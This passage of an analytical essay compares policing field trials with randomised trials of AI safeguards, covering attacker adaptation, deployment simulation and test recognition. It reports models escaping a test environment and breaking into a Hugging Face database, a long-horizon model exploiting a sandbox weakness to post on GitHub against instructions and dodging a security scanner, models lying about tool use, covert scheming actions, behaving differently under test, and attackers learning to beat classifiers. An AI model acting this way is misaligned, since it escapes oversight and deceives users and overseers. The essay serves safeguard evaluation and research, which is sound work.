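A safeguard trial needs the same correction if the developer splits control accounts by whether their owner also has a treated account, then compares the two groups. If 10% of accounts are treated, a control account has an 86% chance of sharing an owner with a treated account when the owner has 20 accounts, and a 10% chance when the owner has two. People with 20 accounts may well cause more harm with or without the trial.

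Weighting cannot account for crimes that moved beyond the area the researchers compared. Blattman and colleagues acknowledge that some offenders may have gone to distant streets where the rewards were high and the risk of arrest low. Crime would then have risen on the distant control streets, making the patrols look more effective than they were. The same error occurs in a misuse trial when a developer fails to link an attacker's accounts.

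### Who moves and who gives up

Blattman and colleagues estimated that there were 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent crimes across treated and nearby streets. Neither change was statistically significant, but the difference between them was significant at the 10% level. The researchers suggest that a thief who needs money will try another street, whereas someone who avoids a fight tonight may not start one tomorrow. The mayor's office estimated that 81% of homicides in 2015 resulted from fights.

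This distinction would matter for AI misuse. At full rollout, the safeguard in the five-tries example stops 80% of actors who give up after one refusal, but 33% of those who make five tries. A trial with many curious users and few determined ones could therefore show a large fall in misuse while revealing little about the people who worry the developer most.

But the evidence from Bogotá is too fragile to settle the point. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (Zhong, 2024) reanalysed the trial with a new test. A standard randomisation test checks whether the patrols had any effect anywhere, so a positive result could come from the treated streets alone. Zhong's test uses only streets whose crime counts should have stayed the same if patrols had no effect beyond a chosen distance. It found displacement of violent crime, significant only at the 10% level, and no significant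 displacement of property crime. This reverses the original pattern. The working paper's estimate for property crime near the extra patrols was also borderline (p = 0.085).

Other policing studies have also reached different conclusions. Blattman and colleagues discuss two reviews of mostly American research, which concluded that extra patrols tend to reduce crime on nearby streets as well. But the median study had fewer than 30 high-crime locations in each arm, and *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) notes that researchers usually look only at the immediate surroundings.

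*Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026) describes a larger trial in Medellín in 2015, in which police increased patrols on 384 of 967 high-crime street segments from about an hour a day to at least 105 minutes. Blattman and colleagues report small direct effects and no general benefit to nearby streets, although car thefts fell on both the targeted streets and those around them.

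Displacement seems clearer when people have a strong reason to continue. Blattman and colleagues cite research from Mexico, where drug trafficking moved to neighbouring municipalities after a crackdown, and an experiment in India, where drunk drivers took other roads to avoid police checkpoints. A determined attacker on an AI service has a similarly strong motive, and switching accounts is usually easier than moving a smuggling route. Developers should probably expect more displacement than the Bogotá police did, at least among attackers who already have several accounts.

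## What goes wrong when attackers learn?

If a developer could link every account to its owner, attackers could not move between arms, and a randomised trial would correctly measure the safeguard's effect. But the estimate would apply only to the weeks in which the trial ran. An attacker whom the safeguard stopped in week two may have found a way past it by month six.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, mention a scheme in India to punish delinquent nurses. It worked at first, but health officials then undermined it, and within 18 months it had no effect. A trial that stopped after the first few months would have found a real benefit.

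### Fifty blocked attempts

Suppose an actor has to see 50 blocked attempts before working out a wording that the new safeguard misses. The actor makes 20 attempts a day, and the developer assigns each attempt to an arm at random. The safeguard blocks 80% of the attempts it screens, and the control arm blocks none. If s is the treatment share, the time the actor needs is

days = 50 / (20 × 0.8 × s) = 3.125 / s

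| Treatment share | Blocked attempts per day | Days until the actor has seen 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 | 31 |
| 25% | 4 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 8 | 6 |
| 100% | 16 | 3 |

By the end of a two-week trial at 10%, the actor has seen about 22 blocks, too few to learn how to get past the safeguard, so it still blocks 80% of the attempts it screens. At full rollout, the same actor would need only three days to find a new wording. If that wording gets past the safeguard 90% of the time, the average block rate over the first six months of full rollout is about 11%. The trial's figure of 80% would be too high for nearly all of the period the developer cares about.

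How much attackers learn depends on the treatment share multiplied by the duration. A two-week rollout at 10% gives them as much experience of the safeguard as 1.4 days of full rollout.

Assigning accounts instead of attempts changes the result. An actor whose only account is in the treatment arm sees 16 blocks a day and gets past the safeguard on the fourth day, whatever the treatment share. The actor now adapts during the trial, but the developer can still miss this by averaging over the whole two weeks. The block rate is 80% for just over three days and 10% for the rest, which averages 26%. An actor with ten accounts, one of them treated, again sees 1.6 blocks a day if it spreads its attempts evenly, and it has little reason to study the safeguard while the other nine accounts still work.

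Real attackers don't all learn after exactly 50 blocks, so suppose instead that each block has a 2% chance of revealing the way round the safeguard. By the end of a two-week trial at 10% rollout, about 36% of actors would have found it, compared with 99% after two weeks of full rollout. The block rate in the treatment arm would fall from 80% to about 55% during the trial, which would be a useful warning if the developer had enough cases to see the trend. In the earlier example of rare harm, the treatment arm was expected to produce only 8 cases, which is too few to show one.

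Some attackers also react late, as one of the Instagram services did when its likes were blocked, so even a trial with plenty of data can end before they react.

### What the trial gives away

The opposite danger is that attackers learn about the safeguard during the trial, before it protects many people. In the example, the safeguard can block each actor 50 times before the actor learns to get past it. A two-week trial at 10% uses up 22 of those blocks while stopping only 8% of the actor's attempts. After full rollout, the remaining 28 last less than two days, instead of the three days that all 50 would have lasted.

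A longer trial makes this worse. If the developer runs the 10% stage for five weeks to collect enough cases of a rare harm, the actor finds the workaround on about day 31 and is ready before the full rollout starts. The developer learns that the safeguard will fail, which is valuable, but by then the safeguard has stopped very little.

A partial rollout also lets attackers compare the new system with the old one. Someone with two accounts can send the same request from both. If only one gets an answer, the new safeguard probably caused the difference, and the attacker can vary the wording until both get answers. After a full rollout, the attacker can no longer query the old system and has to guess why a request failed.

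How much this matters depends on how long the safeguard would have lasted anyway. If attackers would beat it within three days of launch, losing a day or so of protection is a small sacrifice for learning whether it works. The loss is greater when the developer has only one chance to surprise attackers, for instance by identifying a large group of abusive accounts before their owners change their behaviour.

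### Illegal fish in Chilean markets

The best evidence on how offenders learn during a randomised trial comes from fish markets in Chile. The country bans catching and selling Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. The national fisheries service, Sernapesca, finds it hard to police thousands of miles of coast, so in September 2015 it sent inspectors to street markets instead. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak randomised where and how often the inspectors went.

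Vendors in these markets travel together in groups called circuits, setting up in one neighbourhood on, say, Wednesdays and Sundays and in another on Tuesdays and Fridays. The trial covered 106 circuits, which served 280 markets in central Chile outside Santiago. Inspectors visited 83 of the circuits, 49 of them once a week and 34 twice a week. Of the same 83, 39 had visits on a predictable schedule and 44 had visits on days that the researchers varied at random. A vendor caught with hake lost the fish and paid a fine of $200, about two weeks' earnings.

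The researchers crossed these inspections with a consumer campaign. In randomly chosen neighbourhoods, Sernapesca sent letters, handed out flyers and put up posters asking people to respect the ban.

To measure sales, 29 mystery shoppers tried to buy hake, even at stalls that had none on display. They made about 900 visits during the ban. The researchers didn't tell the shoppers which markets were in which arm, and the inspectors didn't know that a study existed.

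Inspections alone reduced the chance of finding fresh hake on display by 17.8 percentage points relative to the control circuits. When the researchers also counted hake that vendors had hidden or passed off as frozen, the reduction was 13.0 points and no longer statistically significant. A regulator who counted only visible fish would have overstated the benefit. The consumer campaign produced almost the same reduction on both measures, 13.3 and 13.1 points, because vendors who faced only the campaign did not hide their hake or pass it off as frozen. Combining the campaign with inspections added almost nothing.

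In the control markets, which had neither inspections nor a campaign, the chance of finding any hake fell by 36 percentage points between the first days of September and the rest of the month. Without this control group, a before-and-after comparison of the inspected markets would have put the effect of inspections at nearly four times the estimate.

The design of the inspections seemed to matter a great deal:

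| Safeguard | Change in the chance of finding any hake (percentage points) | 95% interval | Estimated cost per fish saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable visits | −6 | −22 to +10 | $13.11 |
| Unpredictable visits | −19 | −38 to −1 | $4.51 |
| Two visits a week | −7 | −26 to +12 | $17.79 |
| One visit a week | −16 | −34 to +1 | $4.13 |
| Consumer campaign only | −13 | −28 to +1 | $4.98 |

Predictable visits were less effective than unpredictable ones (p = 0.036). Vendors who could predict the visits could sell on other days. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also find that a vendor was more likely to sell hake in a market that inspectors had not visited than in one they had. That comparison is weaker evidence because Sernapesca chose which market within a circuit to visit.

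The result for frequency is more surprising and much less certain. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak write that frequent visits "backfired", but a gap at least as large as theirs would occur about 28% of the time even if frequency made no difference. They also did not specify before seeing the data how they would test vendors' learning.

The weekly figures make the explanation more believable. Hake sales fell by similar amounts under both inspection frequencies at the start of the month, but by the end more hake was on sale where inspectors came twice a week. Few stalls hid or froze their hake at first. By the end of September, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling it in inspected areas did one or the other, and after a fourth visit almost all of them did.

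Vendors hid hake in coolers behind the price board. Some put it on ice and claimed it was frozen fish caught in August, before the ban. Inspectors were lenient about this, though many vendors told the mystery shoppers that the fish was fresh. The researchers hadn't expected the freezing tactic and added it to their records only because the shoppers noticed it early. If researchers fix the list of evasions before a trial, they may miss ones that attackers invent during it.

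Vendors in the control group also learned. About 4% of vendors in uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected one hid or froze their hake in case inspectors came, while none farther away did. A few other control vendors had frozen their fish in the first week and then stopped, apparently because they realised that nobody was checking. Attackers in the control arm of a safeguard trial could likewise hear about the new safeguard from others or discover that they don't face it.

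### Why more inspections can mean more sales

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the frequency result with a model in which each visit teaches the vendor two things, that inspectors are around and how to avoid a fine. The vendor's belief that inspectors will come on day t is

belief = (α₀ + Y) / (α₀ + α₁ + t − 1)

Here Y is the number of visits so far. The numbers α₀ and α₁ represent the vendor's initial belief, as if the vendor had already seen α₀ days with a visit and α₁ days without one. The larger they are, the more slowly this belief changes.

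The vendor also becomes better at hiding fish. The model describes this with a function g(Y), the probability that hiding avoids a fine when inspectors do come, which rises with the number of visits. If v is the profit from selling hake, Ω the fine and c the cost of hiding, the vendor expects to gain

selling openly: v − Ω × belief

selling hidden fish: v − Ω × belief × (1 − g(Y)) − c

The vendor chooses the larger, or sells no hake if both are negative.

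Suppose the profit is $15 a day, the fine is $200 and hiding costs $2. The vendor starts with α₀ = 1 and α₁ = 19, which puts the believed chance of a fine at 5%, so the expected fine is $10 and selling openly is profitable. Suppose also that after ten market days one vendor has had two visits and another has had five, and that hiding avoids 10% of fines after two visits and 70% after five.

| | Two visits | Five visits |
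|---|---|---|
| Belief that inspectors will come | 3/30 = 10% | 6/30 = 20% |
| Expected fine when selling openly | $20 | $40 |
| Expected fine when hiding, plus the $2 cost | $20 | $14 |
| Best choice when hake earns $15 | Sell no hake | Sell hidden hake |

The vendor with more visits is more afraid of inspectors but still sells, because the extra visits have made hiding worthwhile.

With more time, the ranking reverses. Both vendors eventually learn to hide fish well, and their beliefs about how often inspectors come approach the true frequencies of 20% and 50%. Hiding then costs the first vendor $14 a day and the second $32, including expected fines, so the first goes back to selling and the second stops. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's own simulation, frequent inspections do worse only between about the 12th and 24th periods. Hiding becomes useful in that simulation after roughly six visits,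 which take 12 periods on average when inspectors come half the time and 20 when they come 30% of the time. Whether a trial finds frequent inspections better or worse could therefore depend on when it stops.

The final reversal happens only if hiding remains fairly unreliable. If vendors could learn to avoid 95% of fines, hiding would cost even the frequently inspected vendor only $7 a day, and that vendor would keep selling.

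The idea that people learn to evade audits is older than the trial. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's 2019 version of *Slippery Fish* discusses theoretical work by Mookherjee and Png, who showed that random audits work better than predictable ones when monitoring is costly and people can hide what they do. Okat later argued that an auditor may do better by auditing less often, even if audits are free, because people who repeatedly face the same method learn its weaknesses.

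After the trial, the Chilean government extended the consumer campaign instead of the inspections, although unpredictable or infrequent visits had cost slightly less per fish saved. It did so because it expected vendors to find more ways round the inspections. This was reasonable given how much vendors had learned in one month, although the trial could not confirm it.

### Drunk drivers in Rajasthan

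Police in Rajasthan, India, took part in a similar trial against drunk driving. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot with 40 police stations in 2010 and a larger round with 183 in 2011, 223 in total. Summaries give other numbers. J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India* lists 183, which matches the second round alone, and the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's *Neighborhood* mentions the 147 stations that the researchers randomly selected to run checkpoints.

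Each police chief ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers. Some stations then held all their checkpoints at the top-ranked place, on the same day of the week where possible, while others moved among the three at random. Stations ran one to three checkpoints a week for one to three months. Drivers had almost no experience of such checks, and in control areas surveyors saw one on only 7 of 925 nights.

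Banerjee and colleagues write in their abstract that rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%. In the body of the paper, those figures are averages over all stations that ran checkpoints, fixed or rotating, during the crackdown and the 90 days after it. For rotating stations alone, they report 35% fewer accidents and 36% fewer deaths. In the 2019 version, Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston report the same 17% and 25% but give 29% and 30% for rotating stations.

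The size of the benefit is therefore less certain than the abstract suggests, but rotation worked better in both versions. Fixed checkpoints had small effects that could easily have been due to chance. The difference between the two strategies is statistically significant for accidents but not for deaths. Night accidents were rare, at about 0.03 per station per day, so a 35% fall means roughly one fewer accident per station every three months. The researchers didn't register the trial with the AEA RCT Registry until 2017, years after it ended, so readers can't check the analysis against a plan made in advance.

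Police caught fewer drunk drivers per night at fixed checkpoints as the checks continued, while the number caught at rotating checkpoints held steady. Many drivers had probably changed their route to avoid the fixed checkpoints, since accidents in the surrounding area did not fall significantly. But a police chief who looked only at arrests might conclude that the fixed checkpoints had cleared drunk drivers from the roads. An AI developer could just as easily misread a fall in blocked requests, which might mean that attackers have given up or that they have found a way around the safeguard.

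In the week after the crackdown, Banerjee and colleagues arranged one last check at each station's second-best place. In areas with rotating checkpoints, police caught 63% fewer drunk drivers there than in control areas. In areas with fixed checkpoints, they caught 32% fewer, although police had not checked that road before. Drivers who saw police on the main road seem to have assumed that the second road was risky too. About 40% of stations did not carry out the check, but the researchers found no sign that the missing stations differed between arms.

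Learning can also strengthen a safeguard, at least for a while. In areas with rotating checkpoints, night accidents stayed low for 90 days after the police stopped running them. Banerjee and colleagues describe drivers' beliefs with a formula like the one for fish vendors, except that drivers learn only on nights when they drive drunk, so someone who has stopped driving drunk cannot discover that the checkpoints have gone.

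More frequent checks seemed to reduce accidents further, although the estimates are too imprecise to be sure. The opposite happened in Chile. A likely reason is that a vendor who watches an inspector search a stall learns where the inspector doesn't look, while a driver who fails a breathalyser test learns that police are on that road but not how to pass the test.

Banerjee and colleagues also used their model to simulate the best way to use 20 checkpoints per station. For drivers who had never faced a crackdown, it was best to spread the checkpoints over 100 days and place 12 of the 20 away from the main road. For drivers who already knew how the police worked, it was best to finish within 20 days and put 90% of the checkpoints on the main road. Those drivers would know that crackdowns could last for weeks and might reach other roads, so a short campaign would be enough. The exact numbers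 are fragile. In the 2019 version, the first campaign lasted 82 days and the second put 75% of its checkpoints on the main road.

Still, the simulation points to a worse problem than a shrinking effect, which is that a trial on inexperienced people may pick the wrong variant for those same people a year later. Likewise, a developer that tests strict and lenient classifiers on attackers who have never faced either could choose the one that experienced attackers find easier to beat.

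### How far this carries over to AI misuse

In both trials, ordinary people adapted within weeks, and both show that adaptation can affect which variant works best. The specific results are harder to apply to an AI service, mainly because attackers lose so little there when an attempt fails.

When a chatbot refuses a request, the user usually loses only a few seconds, whereas a vendor caught with hake lost two weeks' earnings, and a drunk driver typically paid a fine of about $50 and temporarily lost the vehicle. In the fish-market model, a penalty this small corresponds to a fine Ω close to zero, and a vendor would then sell openly however often inspectors came. Attackers still learn from refusals what the classifier detects, but refusals do little to discourage them from trying again. Suspending accounts increases the penalty, but only to whatever it takes to get a new account.

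For the same reason, a developer shouldn't conclude from Chile that screening fewer requests would work better. Infrequent inspections could work because vendors, fearing that an inspector might come, stopped selling even on days when none did. An attacker who risks nothing will keep trying, and every unscreened request can succeed. Inspectors also can't be in every market at once, whereas a developer can run a low-cost classifier on all of its traffic.

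Attackers on AI services can also share what they learn much more easily than the people evading enforcement in Rajasthan and Chile. In Rajasthan, Banerjee and colleagues found no sharp drop in arrests in the few days after each checkpoint, which they would have expected if news had spread quickly among drivers. In Chile, evasion reached some uninspected markets, but only nearby ones. A working attack prompt can reach thousands of people in a day, and they can use it without repeating the work of finding it.

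In the fifty-block example, ten actors who pool their results at a 10% treatment share see 16 blocks a day, as many as one actor sees at full rollout. They find a way around the safeguard in three days, instead of the 31 that one actor would need alone. Once they post the method, people who have never encountered the safeguard can get past it on the first try. The developer then can't treat actors as independent when estimating how quickly the effect will decay, because the fastest learner determines the outcome for everyone who reads the post.

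Automation speeds up learning more. An actor whose software makes 2,000 attempts a day sees 50 blocks in under eight hours at a 10% share and in 45 minutes at full rollout. Rate limits and suspensions would slow this down, but such an actor would probably still adapt within the two-week trial. Short trials are therefore most misleading about attackers who work by hand, keep their methods private, or need weeks to build something new. Some of the most dangerous actors may be among them, since someone planning serious harm has good reasons to avoid public forums and thousands of conspicuous requests.

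Pre-release red-teaming results depend heavily on whether the attackers can respond to what they see. Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks have often done much worse against attacks adapted to them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found this for defences against malicious instructions hidden in the material that an AI agent reads.

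A small live trial can resemble a test against a fixed set of attacks, even though its attackers are real. If the new safeguard handles 10% of traffic, most attempts still reach the old system, so attackers have little reason to change methods that work there. The developer is then mostly measuring how well the new safeguard blocks attacks written for the old one.

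## What changes when the behaviour under test is the model's own?

Sometimes the developer wants to stop the model itself from misbehaving, whatever the user intends. For example, a chatbot might claim to have run searches it didn't, or an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) might delete files without permission. The safeguard might be extra training or a check on the agent's actions, and the developer can still apply it to a random share of accounts. But the adversary, if there is one, is now the model, which differs from a crowd of human attackers in ways that affect the trial.

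### One model in every conversation

While a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) stay fixed, it carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless the product gives it a memory. It can adapt within a long session, but without a memory it can't learn from inspections over a month as the Chilean fish vendors did. Between training runs, the model is therefore more stable than any population of attackers. When the developer retrains the model, every copy changes at once, and results from the old version may not apply to the new one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that evidence that justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

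Suppose a trial with 500,000 conversations per arm shows that a model trained against deception deceives users 20% less often than its predecessor. The developer now has a precise estimate of what it gains by replacing the old model with this one. It knows much less about the training method, because the trial tested only one model produced by that method, and a second run of the same training might produce a model that deceives 5% less often, or 35% less.

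Agents that share a model can also fail at the same time. Imagine 10,000 people who each have a 1% chance of misusing a service in any given week. About 100 will misuse it every week, so a two-week trial will easily detect the problem. Now imagine 10,000 agents running the same model, which fails only under some shared condition, such as a fault in a tool they all use. If that condition occurs in one week out of 100 and makes all 10,000 agents fail, the average is still 100 failures a week, but there is a 98% chance that none will occur during a two-week trial.

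Copies can also affect one another directly. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. Thezvi's *AI #178* describes the attackers as a swarm of agents. If agents in different arms can exchange messages or edit the same files, one agent's discovery can change what the others do, so the arms interfere.

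The most serious acts may also be too rare to show up in a trial. Suppose a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, on a service that handles 10 million a day. A two-week trial on 1% of traffic covers 1.4 million conversations and has an 87% chance of containing no such event. Even then, the result would be consistent with up to about 21 events a day at full rollout (the 95% upper limit).

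### Answering old conversations again

Common misbehaviour is easier to measure, and a developer can estimate some of it before releasing a new model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the candidate model write the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour, and graders built on GPT-5 Thinking count instances of 20 known kinds. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the result with the forecast.

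This partly avoids the fundamental problem of causal inference, because the old and new models can both answer the same message. It also prevents people in one arm from affecting the other. But the conversation stops after that answer, so a user can't reword a refused request, and the method is therefore a poor guide to misuse by determined people. Some mistakes also become visible only later. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, gives the example of a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, which came to light when the user ran it and complained.

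Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out conversations with attached files, as well as those from business customers, developers using the API and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

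OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) correctly describes the GPT-5.4 forecasts as pre-registered, but the forecasts in the main analysis did not exist when OpenAI decided to release the model. The researchers registered a first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They hadn't yet looked at the real rates, so they couldn't tune the new forecasts to fit.

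### How close the forecasts came

Across the three forecast releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast was about 15 or 7. Most forecasts fell within a factor of five, but a few were much worse. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4:

| Misbehaviour per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 after release | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
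|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

In the first row, lying about tools, which includes inventing their results, became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly. The worst error is in the last row. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had run a search, occurred at 21 times the forecast rate. Compared with GPT-5.2's record, the forecast implied that the problem would nearly disappear.

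Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler methods, one of which uses OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", messages that made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where the real rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times and the challenging prompts 7 times. The simulation also gave better estimates of GPT-5.4's rates in 6 of 9 categories. That advantage is only just statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers don't count it as confirmation because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the results.

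The other method assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. The simulation did not beat it overall. It was closer in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. The median error, calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, is about 1.5 for both methods.

OpenAI emphasises the categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation was more accurate in 8 of 11. Large changes matter most for a release decision, but this selection favours the simulation, because a method that predicts no change is necessarily wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in those categories. A developer also can't know beforehand which categories will change.

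For testing a safeguard, predicting whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common is more useful than predicting its absolute rate. The researchers predicted the direction of each change by comparing a simulation of the new model with one of the old, so errors common to both partly cancelled. A developer could do the same with a model before and after training against deception. The developer should then check the result in live use, which is feasible for common misbehaviour. At GPT-5.4's rate of lying about tools, detecting a drop by half would take about 23,000 conversations per arm, each from a different user.

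The audit for unknown problems has a shorter track record. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This was the only new kind of misalignment the researchers identified in the ChatGPT traffic. One success with a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence that the audit would catch rarer ones, and OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

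### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because users change or because the simulation is unrealistic. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment. The users and topics then matched the deployment, so any remaining error had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfectly realistic, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold.

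This supports one assumption behind any trial, that the population stays the same, but only for ordinary users moving between similar models. A release that gives the model new tools or attracts new attackers could change the conversations far more.

Williams and colleagues suspect that the worst errors arose because they generated replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since fixed. Tool use is a harder problem because an agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each depending on files and websites that have changed since the original session. Recreating the original files and websites is often impossible, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

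OpenAI addresses this by having a second model simulate the tools' responses. The researchers tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used its coding agent, Codex. They gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. Another model then saw a real and a simulated continuation side by side and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulation 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of the extra material, and 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, when it had all of it.

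Both the simulator and the judge were versions of GPT-5.4, so a more capable model might still notice the difference between simulated and real sessions. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4's own sessions, the misbehaviour rates roughly matched the real ones. The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but readers can't check this without published rates from GPT-5.5's actual use.

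Other companies use simpler simulations for a more modest purpose. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank screens customer-service agents with made-up tool responses. Running 100 simulated sessions takes under ten minutes, and the screening has caught failed tool calls. The bank still bases deployment decisions on results with real customers.

### A test with public chats

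Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's work because they don't have its users' conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Five newer OpenAI models each answered about 100,000 of these conversations, and the researchers compared the models' rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

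Williams and colleagues call their predictions "surprisingly accurate", which is fair only by a loose standard. The forecasts correlated with the real rates (r = 0.65), and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the average error was 2.44 times with WildChat and 1.75 times with recent ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat were right 64% of the time about which of two models would do better in a given category, compared with 50% by chance.

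The old chats were much less useful for the misbehaviour most relevant to agents, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Errors in those categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they rarely placed a model partway through a long job as an agent.

Sheahan and Carroll work at OpenAI and checked the forecasts using its graders and private data, so their study tests whether outsiders could use the method but is not an independent replication. An outside group could run the public half today but would have no real rates to check its forecasts against.

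### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is, and a safeguard can seem to work because it makes the model more likely to suspect a test. Suppose a model deceives in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in none it takes to be tests. Before new training, it recognises 20% of the test cases, so its measured deception rate is 8%. Afterwards it recognises 80%, and the rate falls to 2%. Measured deception has fallen by 75%, although the model's behaviour in real situations hasn't changed.

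OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training its o3 model to reason about a set of rules against scheming reduced covert actions, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. OpenAI warns that some of the fall may have happened because the model became better at recognising tests.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared six models in a test of whether they respect warnings with similar situations in real Codex use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their guesses about the test's purpose seem to have affected the results. Models succeeded in 61% of attempts where they correctly identified the purpose, but in only 23% of those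 where they guessed it was resistance to malicious instructions, perhaps because they treated a genuine warning as a trick. The researchers matched the test and real cases only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Deployment simulation does well on this problem, at least for chat. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, but 99 to 100% of conventional test cases. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

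In those simulations, however, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. A candidate model normally continues a conversation in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might detect that they aren't its own. Some evidence suggests that this matters little so far. GPT-5.4 mentioned being evaluated 2.7 times per 100,000 replies when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations, and 2.2 times in real use. But OpenAI later wrote, in an account of how it measures alignment, that inconsistent tool responses can still reveal a simulation, and that newer models detect them more easily.

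A trial on a random share of live traffic avoids most of this, because the users, files and consequences are real. The model may still suspect a test. In the Codex sessions that Hsu and Arnesen studied, models mentioned being evaluated in 5 to 24% of real cases. The same suspicions will arise after the rollout, so they belong in the estimate and don't in themselves bias the trial. Bias appears when conditions change between the trial and the rollout. If an agent has few permissions during the first stage, or if its instructions reveal that the stage is experimental, it may behave worse after the expansion. Randomising accounts can't remove this bias, because every copy in the treatment arm gets the same cues.

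Another limitation of live trials is that blocking a harmful action prevents the developer from seeing what the model would have done next. Blocking is clearly worth that loss for the most serious actions, but developers then have to look for those actions outside live trials. OpenAI uses auditing agents that keep altering a task until a model misbehaves, which can show what the model is capable of doing but not how often it will do it.

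### The long-horizon model that OpenAI paused

In 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to an unreleased model that could work on a problem for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the model misbehaved in ways that the company's tests before deployment had missed. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post the results of a programming contest only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions said to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then submitted the results on GitHub. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and deliberately worked around a security scanner that had stopped it.

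OpenAI paused access. It wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause them, and gave users more control. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access first, under continued monitoring. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

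Some of this evidence needs no control arm. A single escape from a sandbox shows that the model can escape and that the earlier tests were inadequate, and that was reason enough to pause. A record of the monitor stopping a harmful action is also good evidence that the monitor works in that case.

It is unclear how much the safeguards reduced misbehaviour. OpenAI designed them after studying these incidents and then tested them on situations where the model had already misbehaved, so they will probably do less well against failures that nobody has seen. The model also doesn't act exactly the same way each time OpenAI replays a situation, so some bad actions would disappear even without the new safeguards. OpenAI could have accounted for this by running each situation several times with both the old and the new safeguards, but it doesn't say whether it did, or how many situations it replayed.

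Weeks without incidents after the return are even harder to interpret. Suppose there were three serious incidents in the first 1,000 sessions and none in the 500 after the pause. If nothing had improved, we would expect 1.5 incidents on average in those 500 sessions, with a 22% chance of seeing none. Staff may also have given the model safer tasks after hearing about the incidents. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. Someone making a simple before-and-after comparison could easily mistake such variation for the effect of a safeguard.

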